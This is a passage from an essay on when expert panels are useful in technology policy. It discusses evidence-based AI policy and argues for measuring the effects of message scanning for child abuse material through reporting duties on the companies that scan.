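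The internet voting statement came from 21 people who agreed on a technical conclusion, and the vetting letter came from 54. Neither group needed a standing panel, because experts disagreed little. A standing panel is worth setting up mainly where experts disagree or officials can find an expert for any position, as they could in the dispute over missile defence.

Waiting for consensus can also be a way to avoid acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by asking for more proof. They accept that evidence should guide policy, but worry that AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release, and that harms which are new or hard to measure will look unproven for longest. They propose that governments first adopt rules that produce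 evidence, such as requirements to register powerful models, report incidents, allow outside audits and protect whistleblowers.

The argument is strong, but computing scholars should recognize that it can also be used against them. In their 2026 letter, the scientists complain that the Commission has not shown that any system avoids the drawbacks they list. A child protection charity could reply that demanding such proof leaves children unprotected in the meantime.

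The two demands differ in who bears the risk in the meantime. When a tobacco company asked for more proof, its customers went on smoking. When scientists ask for proof before a government searches everyone's messages, people keep a right they already have, though some children may suffer abuse that scanning would have revealed. That harm is real, and a scholar should say how to measure it. Casper and colleagues' proposal suggests a way. Companies that already scan could be required to publish how many items they flag, how many of those a person confirms as illegal, and how many lead the police to a child in danger. Negotiators could attach that duty to the permission that runs until April 2028, which would give them nearly a year and a half of figures before they decide whether to renew it.
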